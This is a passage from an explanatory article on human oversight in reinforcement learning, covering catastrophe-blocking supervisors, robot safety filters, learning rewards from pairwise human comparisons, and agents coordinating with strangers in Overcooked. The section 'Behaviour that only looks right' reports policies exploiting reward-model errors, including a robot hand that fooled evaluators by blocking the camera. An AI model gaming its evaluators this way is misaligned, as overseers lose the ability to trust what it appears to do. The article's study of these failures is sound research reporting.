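To test this explanation, they counted how often an agent that had learned Pong still attempted a catastrophe with the Blocker in place. It did so in about one game out of 80. When they switched learning off, the rate fell to about one in 330, and it fell to zero if the agent also had to choose its most probable action every time. With learning on, an agent that always chose its most probable action attempted a catastrophe more often, in about one game out of 13. The probability that its policy gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion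 and three in ten.

This is a problem for any method that relies on the agent's memory of past harm. A Blocker does not forget if it stays fixed while the agent learns.

### How long a person has to watch

The Blocker needs enough examples of catastrophic actions to recognise new ones, and the person has to look at everything the agent does in between. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

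watching time = time per look × catastrophic examples needed ÷ share of looks that are catastrophic

If a person takes one second to check each action, one action in 1,000 is catastrophic, and the Blocker needs 1,000 examples of catastrophic actions, the person must check a million actions. That takes about 278 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. If catastrophic actions are a hundred times rarer, collecting the same 1,000 examples takes a hundred times as long.

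| Case | Time per look | Examples | Catastrophic share | Watching time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1 second | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 278 hours |
| The same with a rarer danger | 1 second | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 27,800 hours |
| Pong, as trained | 0.8 seconds | 120 | 1 in 166 | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, with an agent that already avoids the zone | 0.8 seconds | 120 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,670 hours |

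Pong needed little human labelling because the danger was simple and the untrained agent kept heading for it. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the danger, and the share of its actions that were catastrophic fell to about 1 in 100,000. If the team had started with such an agent, it would have needed 110 days of continuous labelling. Better sample efficiency can therefore increase the human work, since an agent that quickly learns to avoid a danger supplies few examples of it.

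Some dangers also appear only late in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player can fall off ledges, agents of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

The Blocker still saves work compared with having a person supervise all of training. A shorter conference version of *Trial without Error* (2018) reports that a person labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours, and that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken an estimated 125 hours. That estimate fits the labelling speed only if the person checks one frame in four, which is how often this agent chose an action.

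A Blocker can also work with more than one agent. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe by agents with other designs, including an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

To reduce the watching time further, Saunders and colleagues suggest agents that seek out catastrophes early, in a simulator if necessary, so that examples accumulate faster. They also suggest letting the person rest while the agent is far from danger. The program that decides when to call the person back must then never miss a new kind of danger, which is as hard as the Blocker's own task.

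### Taking over from a learning driver

Saunders and colleagues could slow the game down to give the supervisor time to react, but real traffic can't be slowed this way. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), the supervisor instead sees on the screen the path that the learning agent is about to take. Five students with driving licences took over, as instructed, when that path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. Their takeovers are less useful for training a Blocker because a takeover may reflect the student's preference rather than danger.

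Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, use a person's takeovers to train the driving policy, in a simulator and on a real unmanned vehicle. When the person overrides the system, the critic learns a value of 1 for the person's action and −1 for the action it replaced. Further updates spread these values to states in which nobody took over, so the designers don't need to write a reward function. The system trains no separate Blocker, so once the person stops supervising, the vehicle depends on what its policy has learned. The researchers list the burden on the supervisor as a central concern.

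### Filters that check each action by calculation

For some dangers, engineers can specify what must never happen and have a program check each action against that rule. The program, called a safety filter or shield, can be in place before training begins and needs no examples of accidents. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, built one for robot arms that work beside people. At every moment, the robot must either be unable to touch a person or be moving with too little energy to injure them. Unlike the limit in a constrained decision process, this one applies at each instant, so safe behavior at other times cannot offset a dangerous moment.

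The filter plans the robot's next short movement and adds a braking manoeuvre to the end. It calculates every position that the robot and each part of the person's body could reach during that time. If they might meet, it compares the robot's kinetic energy with an injury limit for that body part. When the whole plan passes, the robot carries out the short movement, and the filter checks a new plan. When a plan fails, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed. A robot that starts from a standstill therefore always has a safe stop available.

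The filter also distinguishes a free contact from one that traps a hand against a table. For a tool with a sharp edge, the limit for a hand is 0.375 joules in a free contact and 0.02 joules when the hand is trapped. With an effective mass of 4.26 kg, which the team calculated for one of its tests, these limits allow speeds of about 42 centimetres per second in a free contact and 10 when the hand is trapped.

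To measure how much the filter slows the robot, the researchers recorded six people each doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes per task while the robot stood still. They then simulated the robot moving between two points on the same table under different filters. With a blunt tool and the new filter, it covered 92.6% of the distance it would have covered without a filter. It covered 82.3% when the new filter did not distinguish between free and trapped contact, and 59.2% with a filter that stops the robot before any contact. In separate collision tests with a measuring device in place of a person, no measured force exceeded its limit.

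The robot followed a fixed path in these tests, so they do not show how well an agent learns with the filter in place. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) connected an earlier version of the filter to learning agents in simulation. The default mode stopped the robot before any collision, which made handing an object to a person impossible, so the developers added a mode that allows contact at very low speed.

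The guarantee holds only if the engineers know several things in advance:

- the largest error and delay in measuring where the person is;
- the fastest that any part of the body can approach the robot, here 1.6 metres per second;
- how far the robot can stray from its planned movement, and the limits on its joint speeds and accelerations;
- the position of every fixed object that could trap someone;
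- the energy that injures each part of the body, for each shape of tool.

It also assumes that the person does not deliberately move into harmful contact. It covers only injuries from contact with the robot, so preventing other damage, such as a dropped circuit board, still requires a person to watch or a Blocker, which might miss it.

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, learned a safety rule for a car-racing simulator without a model of how the car moves. They used reinforcement learning to estimate

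Q(x, u) = the smaller of the present safety margin and the best Q available at the next step

where x is the state, u is the driver's action, and the margin is the distance to the edge of the track or the nearest car. Q estimates the smallest margin the car will ever have if it takes action u and then drives as safely as possible. Ordinary values add up rewards, but this one takes a minimum, so good driving later cannot compensate for a crash. The filter chooses the action closest to the driver's own that keeps Q above a set fraction of the best value available.

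Learning Q took 12.8 million simulated steps over three weeks. The team deliberately steered the car into dangerous situations, much as Saunders and colleagues had suggested. In a test with 83 people in three groups, drivers with the filter were safer and more satisfied than those without one. But any guarantee depends on the learned Q being correct, which the team did not set out to prove.

Other recent filters give probabilistic guarantees. *SHIELD* (2025) uses recordings of a humanoid robot to learn how its real movements differ from a simple model, and allows for that uncertainty when steering the robot around obstacles. *X-Safe* (2026) guards robot arms against collisions, but only where the surroundings hardly move.

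People make such guarantees harder to maintain. Yu (2026), in *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, warns that a filter based on records of how people moved can become unreliable when people adapt to the robot. Thumm and colleagues' filter avoids this problem by allowing for any movement up to 1.6 metres per second, but it sometimes slows the robot for movements that nobody makes.

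## A simulated robot taught by comparing pairs of video clips

A person who blocks dangerous actions tells a learning system what not to do, but someone still has to define what it should do, which is hard for some tasks. For example, few people could steer Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, through a backflip to demonstrate it, and it is not obvious what formula would reward a good one. But almost anyone can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on choices of this kind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

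*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning from comparisons to two papers from 2011. Christiano and colleagues later made it work with large neural networks, on tasks that take millions of steps of practice. Researchers now often cite their paper as the origin of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From comparisons to a reward

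Three processes run at the same time, so the simulator keeps running while a person compares clips. In the first, the policy practises in the simulator and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, except that its reward comes from a reward model. The second takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from this practice and shows them to the person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The third trains the reward model on these answers.

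The reward model is a neural network that gives every step a score. Adding up the scores of the steps in a clip gives the clip's total, R. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons, turns two totals into a predicted choice:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

The chance that a person prefers a clip depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the totals are equal, each clip has a 50% chance. If clip 1 scores one point more, its chance is 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

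Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible:

loss = −sum over all comparisons of ln P(the clip the person chose)

If the model gave a clip a 73% chance of being chosen, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the person chose that clip and 1.31 if they chose the other. In the second case, the update narrows the gap between the two totals. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the program discards pairs that the person could not compare. Because nobody scores individual steps, the model has to learn from many overlapping comparisons which steps influenced the choices. On the robot tasks, each clip lasts 15 to 60 steps, so one answer covers 30 to 120 steps.

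People also press the wrong key. With a gap of ten points, the plain formula gives a wrong answer almost no probability, so one slip adds 10 to the loss and distorts the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is a coin flip. The same slip then adds only about 3, and the predicted chance that a person picks a clip with a one-point lead drops from 73% to 71%. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a little inconsistency is useful, because the rate of "wrong" answers indicates how close the two clips are. Answers from a person who never errs would show only which clip is better.

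Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. The model learned more from each comparison when the clips were longer, but less per frame. With very short clips, viewers spent most of their time working out what was going on. The team therefore chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

### Few judgements, many steps

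Hopper learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat them after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience in the same period, in a simulator that ran much faster than real time. The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes of footage, or about 1% of that experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

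| Task | Comparisons | Human time | Practice in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, backflips | 900 | Under an hour | About 70 hours |
| Enduro (Atari), driving level with other cars | 1,300 | About an hour | 4 million frames |
| Ordinary Atari games, each | 5,500 | About 5 hours | 50 million steps |

Christiano and colleagues report that people judged less than 1% of the steps. In the ordinary Atari games, 11,000 clips of 25 steps come to 275,000 steps out of 50 million, or 0.55%. Leike, Martic and Legg give a lower figure, around 0.1%, in *Learning through human feedback* (2017).

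So the method reduces the number of human judgements needed, but not the number of machine steps. The policy still needs about as much practice as it would with an ordinary reward, and it learned more slowly on two of the Atari games. At 15 steps a second, 50 million steps would take 39 days of uninterrupted play, whereas the robot arm that learned to insert a memory card took 32,000 steps.

This hardly matters in a simulator. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing for one Atari game cost about $25, and that 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage cost about $36. Because the two costs were so close, they saw little to gain from asking even fewer questions. But with a physical robot, seventy hours of jumping and falling would cost far more than an hour of someone's time, and could well destroy the machine.

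*PEBBLE* (2021) reduces both counts. The agent first explores without any reward, so that the first clips show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. It also learns off-policy from all its stored steps. The stored rewards come from older versions of the reward model, so the system rescores every step whenever the model changes. *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?* proves that exploring before asking reduces the number of comparisons needed, though only for rewards with a simple mathematical form.

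On eight simulated robot tasks with a known reward, policies trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as policies trained on that reward. The team also tested a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, people's answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. The exception was a task in which a four-legged robot had to walk. People's answers led to better results there, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

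The Atari results varied by game. The researchers blanked out the on-screen score so that the reward model could not use it. In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, 3,300 answers from the human model brought the agent close to ordinary training, but in Breakout and Space Invaders it never caught up. With real people, the Qbert agent failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, the agent trained by contractors did better than one trained on the real score. An agent that acts at random almost never overtakes a car, so it earns almost no points in ordinary training, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

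Each curve for real human feedback comes from only one training run. For the backflip, the researchers themselves answered the questions, and the evidence that the training worked is a video because there was no score to measure the backflip by.

### Choosing which clips to show

The answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, and many answers carry much less. If both clips show the robot lying on its back, the model learns almost nothing from the person's choice.

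Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the person's answers. They generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed the person the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

Part of the difficulty is that a model can be unsure of an answer for two reasons. It may not know what the person wants, or it may expect the person to find the clips equally good. Only in the first case is the question worth asking. Expected information separates the two:

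expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

H is the entropy of the answer, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. The first term measures how uncertain the answer is overall. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew which reward model was correct. With two equally plausible models, the calculation looks like this:

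| Chance that the person prefers clip 1, model A / model B | Uncertainty about the answer | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 51% / 49% | 1 bit | 0.0003 bits |
| 95% / 5% | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |

All three questions would score the same if they were ranked only by how uncertain the answer is. Counting which clip each model favours would rank the second question as highly as the third, because the models favour opposite clips in both. Expected information is highest for the third question, which is also easy to answer because both models predict that the person will clearly prefer one clip.

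*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) tested this on people. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order. Half were chosen to maximise expected information, and half by volume removal, an older rule that tries to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible. Volume removal produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart. Participants then watched behaviour trained on each set of answers in simulated driving and tossing tasks, and in both they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-based questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) attributes the indistinguishable pairs to the rule itself, which ignores the person's ability to answer, so a pair of equally good clips can score as well as a useful one.

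Calculating expected information requires a set of plausible reward models, and for large neural networks each extra model needs another round of training. Zhou and Biyik avoid this by tracking uncertainty along only a few directions in which the network's weights can vary. Their method updates its estimate after each answer and can then draw as many reward models as it needs. On simulated control tasks, it learned preferences at least as efficiently as four other approaches. In the main experiments, however, the answers came from a program, which, unlike a person, does not get tired or find two clips confusing.

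It is still unclear how much careful selection helps. Kaufmann and colleagues report that choosing by uncertainty usually beats random choice, that random choice sometimes does just as well, and that nobody knows which rule suits which task. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared the two for language models, using equal numbers of questions, and found random choice hard to beat. One possible reason is that a capable model's own outputs already make a good pool of questions, leaving little for a selection rule to improve.

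Even an informative question is wasted if the answer would not change what the system does. Zhang and colleagues base their method for querying a simulator on this idea. In their drug-response test, the method had to choose the better of two cancer drugs for each of six types of tumour. It made few queries about lung cancer, which carried 42% of the weight in the final score, because one drug was clearly better. Over half the queries were about colorectal cancer, where the drugs were almost equal but the choice still mattered. The method settled on a near-best set of choices after about 6,000 queries, a third as many as an even spread required.

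Each of those queries looked up a cell line's response in existing data, so nobody had to compare anything. At the pace of the Atari contractors, a person would need most of a working day to answer 6,000 queries. The principle should still carry over to clips. Once the robot has stopped falling, there is no point in asking a person to rank two clips of it falling.

### Asking only when learning stalls

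The rules so far determine what to ask, while *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) addresses when to ask. Its method, SPARQ, triggers a request for help if performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It then waits for a while before it can make another request, and it stops when the interaction budget runs out. The supervisors in the Q-OIL study took over a robot arm at similar moments.

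| Method | Successful grasps | Share of budget used | Requests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| Asking at every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |
| Asking at random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |

SPARQ matched constant querying with half the feedback, but random querying also matched it, with slightly less feedback than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the test being simple, so that help is about equally useful at any moment. They report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random querying, but they didn't repeat the experiment with different random starts, so that difference could be luck.

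The "human" in these trials was a program that supplied the next action, so its help was closer to a correction than to a comparison. Corrections can also be turned into comparisons. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) does this by treating the person's action as preferred to the robot's. The only task was for a simulated arm to pick up a cube whose position it already knew. Even constant querying used barely a quarter of the budget, so the experiment never tested the method in the situation it was designed for, when help is about to run out.

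### Behaviour that only looks right

Like the assembly robot with its success classifier, a policy trained on a reward model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose a robot could behave in 1,000 different ways, all equally good, and the model's errors in scoring them have a standard deviation of one point. The behaviour with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring behaviour among far more than 1,000.

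Christiano and colleagues saw the effect when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern forever. Leike and colleagues explain that a policy keeps reaching new situations after the feedback stops, and the reward model can greatly overestimate the reward there. The stretching app with no record of a reminder at seven in the morning had the same problem.

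Fresh comparisons help because the policy's behaviour reveals the error. If endless volleys score well, the policy learns to play them, and they appear in the next clips. The person judges them worse, the reward model lowers their score, and the policy learns to do something else. The team therefore spread the questions over the whole of training. On the robot tasks, they asked a quarter of the questions about the untrained policy's random movements and the rest at a falling rate, which had halved after 2 million steps. In the Atari games, they trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that old answers did not outweigh new ones.

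This protection depends on people recognising bad behaviour. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera. The evaluators approved because the hand appeared to be holding the object.

More comparisons of the same kind would have made this worse, because the reward model already predicted people's choices correctly and each new answer reinforced the trick. Choosing comparisons on which several reward models disagreed would not have exposed it either, since every model trained on those answers would have given the clip a high score. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth more easily.

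They could do that because they had noticed the trick, in a scene simple enough to check from another angle. Such a trick is much harder to notice when the evaluator can't check the result, a problem that also arises with chat assistants trained on their users' reactions. Kaufmann and colleagues list the exploitation of errors in human judgement as one reason researchers disagree about how far RLHF can align a system's goals with people's.

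### How far tests with real robots have got

A simulated one-legged robot can't hurt the person evaluating it. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) looked for studies in which robots learned from the feedback of people who work with or near them. They screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20. Each study had to involve real participants and measure effects on them as well as on the robot.

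Seven of the 20 studies used preferences between options, and the others used ratings, corrections or demonstrations. Ten had fewer than 25 participants, and the larger studies did not recruit the kinds of people who would eventually use the robots. Many took place in computer simulations or mock-ups of a workplace. Only one measured whether people felt safe around the robot, and only one measured trust. Since the review left out studies that measured only the robot, it undercounts the technical work, but it shows how little anyone knows about what this training is like for the people involved.

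Coroiu and colleagues then ran their own experiment on when to ask for feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted the contents of crates while a humanoid robot brought and removed them. They could give a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance. The question appeared after every third crate for 21 of them, and the other 23 opened it whenever they liked.

The prompted group gave more answers than the other group, an average of 9.2 against 5.2, with no clear difference in mental effort. But 93% of their answers were positive, compared with 78%, and their answers were a poorer guide to how safe they reported feeling in a questionnaire afterwards. People who could choose when to give feedback apparently did so when the robot came too close. Prompts arrived just after a crate had been delivered, when the uncomfortable moment had often passed. Any rule for selecting questions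 may share this weakness, because it leaves the timing to the system.

The robot did not learn from any of these answers, so the experiment can't show that better-timed feedback would have produced a safer robot. The researchers also excluded four people who never gave feedback. In a real workplace, such silence would leave the reward model with nothing to learn from.

The robot still needs practice. In several of the reviewed projects, it trained in simulation before it interacted with a participant. In four of them, a program first supplied artificial human feedback because real people could not have provided enough.

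## A cooking game in which agents learn to work with strangers

An agent that will work with people needs a partner to practise with, but reinforcement learning takes millions of practice steps, which is more than people have time for. Researchers therefore train the agent with programs as partners, then test it with people it has never met. They call the problem zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without practising together first.

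*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study this problem. Many other teams have since used it. Two players share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each step, a player can move one cell, wait, or use whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, put the soup on a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps, or about a minute.

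The five layouts make cooperation hard in different ways:

- Cramped Room has so little space that the players easily block each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts one player close to the ingredients and the other close to the serving counter.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop in which both players have to go round the same way.
- Forced Coordination separates the players. One has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving counter.
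- Counter Circuit has a long counter in the middle, and passing onions across it is faster than carrying them around.

### Why practice with a copy fails

In self-play, an agent practises with a copy of itself. This method has produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake can hurt it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent picks a move that earns 3 points against the best reply and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it picks a move that earns 8 points if its partner replies well but only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

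A partner can also do something perfectly sensible that the agent has never met. Suppose that in Coordination Ring a pair delivers ten soups if both players go the same way round and two if they keep bumping into each other:

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 10 soups | 2 soups |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 2 soups | 10 soups |

If the partner goes clockwise with probability p, going clockwise yields 10p + 2(1 − p) soups on average, and going anticlockwise yields 2p + 10(1 − p). At p = 0.5, both yield 6. If p rises by chance to 0.51, clockwise yields 6.08 and anticlockwise 5.92, so the agent learns to go clockwise slightly more often. Its partner is a copy, so p rises too, and the advantage grows until both always go clockwise. In another training run, p may fall below 0.5 by chance, and both would learn to go anticlockwise.

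Two agents that both go clockwise deliver ten soups, and so do two that both go counterclockwise. But with a newcomer who is equally likely to go either way, the clockwise agent averages only six. It could stay close to ten by watching which way the newcomer set off and following, but it gets no practice at this in self-play because its copy never goes counterclockwise.

Carroll and colleagues saw this happen with people. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents kept colliding with a person until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one.

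### A partner imitated from recorded games

Carroll and colleagues replaced the copy with a model of a human player. They recorded pairs of people playing, and after discarding very poor games they had 12 to 17 per layout. That came to about 18,000 steps, or 45 minutes at the speed of their later tests. They split the recordings in half and trained one model on each half to predict which of six actions a person would take next. The models took as input 64 features of the game, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. The models sometimes got stuck, so the team made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

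The researchers trained the agent with one human model and used the other to stand in for an unknown person in tests. On most layouts, an agent that trained only with the human model learned to let the model do all the cooking. The team therefore started training with self-play and gradually switched to the human model over several million steps.

Trusting such a model completely is risky. A planning program calculated its best moves on the assumption that its partner would do exactly what the human model predicted. It played well with that model, but when its partner was the model built from the other half of the recordings, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

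The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent on all five layouts. Agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than both self-play agents and agents trained in a small population. They beat both in three layouts and roughly matched the better of the two in the others. The study measured only the score, so it does not show which partner people liked.

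The team left out 41 games, some because the recordings were broken and others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The uncooperative players also put the agent in situations that its human model had never produced.

### A population that includes beginners

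Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent without any recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents differ only in their random starting values, but that is enough for them to settle on different habits. The program saves a copy of each agent every 10 million steps and keeps three copies per agent: the untrained one, the one that earned about half the final score, and the fully trained one.

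The 96 saved partners then stop learning. A new agent plays each game with one of them, chosen at random, and must adapt to its partner because the partner cannot adjust. The agent has a memory of the game so far, so it can work out how its partner plays and respond.

Agents cooperated better when they had trained with half-trained and untrained partners as well as experts. In tests with a human model, these agents delivered 10.6 soups per game, while agents trained only with experts delivered 4.7. With a partner that had never been trained, they delivered 8.6 and 1.0 respectively. Deliveries with the human model also rose as the training population grew, from 8.4 with four agents to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off.

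In the main test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing set of partners and earned ten cents for every soup. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other kind of agent. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred. They favoured Fictitious Co-Play agents over agents trained by self-play, agents trained with each other in a population, and agents trained with a human model, though the last preference only just reached significance (p = 0.047).

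People clearly preferred agents trained with a human model to those from the mutually trained population, even though the two delivered about the same number of soups. Several participants commented on whether a partner adapted to them. One noticed that some partners moved around him or her, while others stayed stuck until the way was clear.

Fictitious Co-Play saves less human time than the phrase "without human data" suggests. The human models in this study needed only 25 recorded games, about 100 minutes of play at five steps a second. To avoid collecting them, the method trained 32 extra agents for a billion steps each, which would take about 200 years in total at the same speed but is practical in a fast simulator. The comparison used only one human model as a training partner, so it can't show that recordings are useless. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining them with a varied population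 of agents.

### Partners who prefer tomatoes

All the partners in Fictitious Co-Play pursue the same score, even if some do it badly. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a kitchen where this causes problems. Players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns points faster. Every partner that Fictitious Co-Play produced for this kitchen made only onion soup.

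Suppose a person dislikes onions and puts two tomatoes in a pot. An agent trained with those partners has learned to fetch onions, so it adds one to the same pot. The mixed soup matches no order and earns nothing, so the agent has both spoiled its partner's plan and lost points. Onions were the better choice when the pot was empty, but once it held two tomatoes, only a third tomato could complete a valid soup.

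Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, adds partners with preferences of their own:

1. List events that a player might care about, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and give each a random weight. The weighted sum of events becomes the partner's hidden reward.
2. Train two agents together. The partner learns to maximise its hidden reward, while the other agent learns to maximise the game's score.
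3. Repeat this with many sets of weights, count how often each partner causes each event, and keep 18 partners whose counts differ widely.
4. Add 18 varied partners that pursue the ordinary score. Train the final agent with partners drawn at random from all 36, using only the game's score as its reward.

A partner with a high weight on tomatoes will fetch them however far away they are. The weights are random, so nobody has to measure what real people like. The researchers prove that some hidden reward can account for any fixed way of playing, but the proof does not cover people who adapt their play to the agent.

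With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 278 points, while agents from three earlier methods scored between 16 and 23. The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five layouts, three with only onions and two with tomatoes. Participants first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and they clearly preferred the new one. They then played to score as high as they could.

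| With people playing for a high score | Three earlier methods | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Distant tomatoes: wrong ingredients added to a pot with tomatoes | 0.37–0.41 | 0.21 |
| Distant tomatoes: tomatoes correctly added to such a pot | 0 | 1.41 |
| Distant tomatoes: score when the person preferred onions | 325–344 | 340 |
| Several orders and three pots: score | 317–324 | 383 |

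Learning to help with tomatoes did not make the agent noticeably worse with people who preferred onions. In two of the simpler onion-only kitchens, all the methods scored about the same. With an average of 12 volunteers per kitchen, small differences could easily be due to chance.

The agent helps with tomato soup because the soup also earns points. If a player wanted to line up plates along the counter, the agent would have no reason to help, since its reward is the game's score. The method also relies on researchers to list the events that people might care about.

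### Unfamiliar situations or real disagreement?

A human model behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it sees more of the game. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this variety, rather than the model's resemblance to a person, might explain most of their results. They thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained in a population had the same problems as self-play agents.

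*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence for that explanation. When the researchers played with the agents that Carroll's team had published, the agents had trouble even in Cramped Room. If a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. They could still have made soup, but they had apparently never seen a kitchen in that state.

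To test the idea, the researchers trained ten agents by self-play. They then trained ten more the same way, except that they periodically paired these agents with each other, saved every tenth situation from the games, and used those situations as starting points for later practice. Each agent still practised only with its own copy, so two agents could not develop a shared habit. The table gives the average score with a copy, then the average with agents from other training runs, which researchers call cross-play.

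| Layout | Ordinary self-play, copy / others | With added starting situations, copy / others |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in the original game come from unfamiliar situations, so the game is a poor test of coordination. Two layouts had almost no gap before the situations were added. In Forced Coordination, the added situations closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap, which supports their conclusion well. They closed a little over half of it in Counter Circuit and only two-fifths in Coordination Ring, the layout where two equally good habits clash. Part of the ring's remaining gap may therefore come from real disagreement about which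 way to go.

The original game also lets both players see everything, so neither has to tell the other anything. OvercookedV2 limits each player's view and shows the recipe to only one of them, who has to let the other know. Wrong deliveries lose points. Two agents that train together can invent a code, such as an onion on the middle counter for one recipe, but a newcomer won't know it. Some kitchens have a button that reveals the recipe for a small penalty. In others, the players have to work out a code during the game from whether deliveries succeed.

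In the simplest kitchen with a button, self-play agents scored 154 with their copies and −55 with other agents. Adding starting situations raised the score with other agents only to −17. Fictitious Co-Play scored 46 with other agents, but only 64 with its own copy. In the simplest kitchen where players had to work out a code, it scored 6 with other agents. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population, and a larger one might have done better. They tested agents only with other agents, so we don't know how well any of these methods would work with a person who knows the recipe.

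### Closing off parts of the kitchen

If unfamiliar situations cause most failures, partners that take unusual routes should help. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produce such partners by penalising them for approaching a chosen situation:

partner's reward = game reward − α / (distance to the blocked situation + ε)

α sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A partner that has to avoid one corner of the ring, for instance, must find another way to deliver soup. The program tells the partner which situation is blocked but does not tell the main agent. The main agent practises about half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners, and its own reward contains no penalty.

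Blocking the only place to pick up plates would make the partner useless. The method therefore estimates how much each blocked situation would reduce total reward, and picks situations with probability proportional to exp(−β × loss), so those with larger losses come up less often. β rises from 0 to 1 during training. At β = 1, a situation whose loss is three units larger than another's comes up about a twentieth as often.

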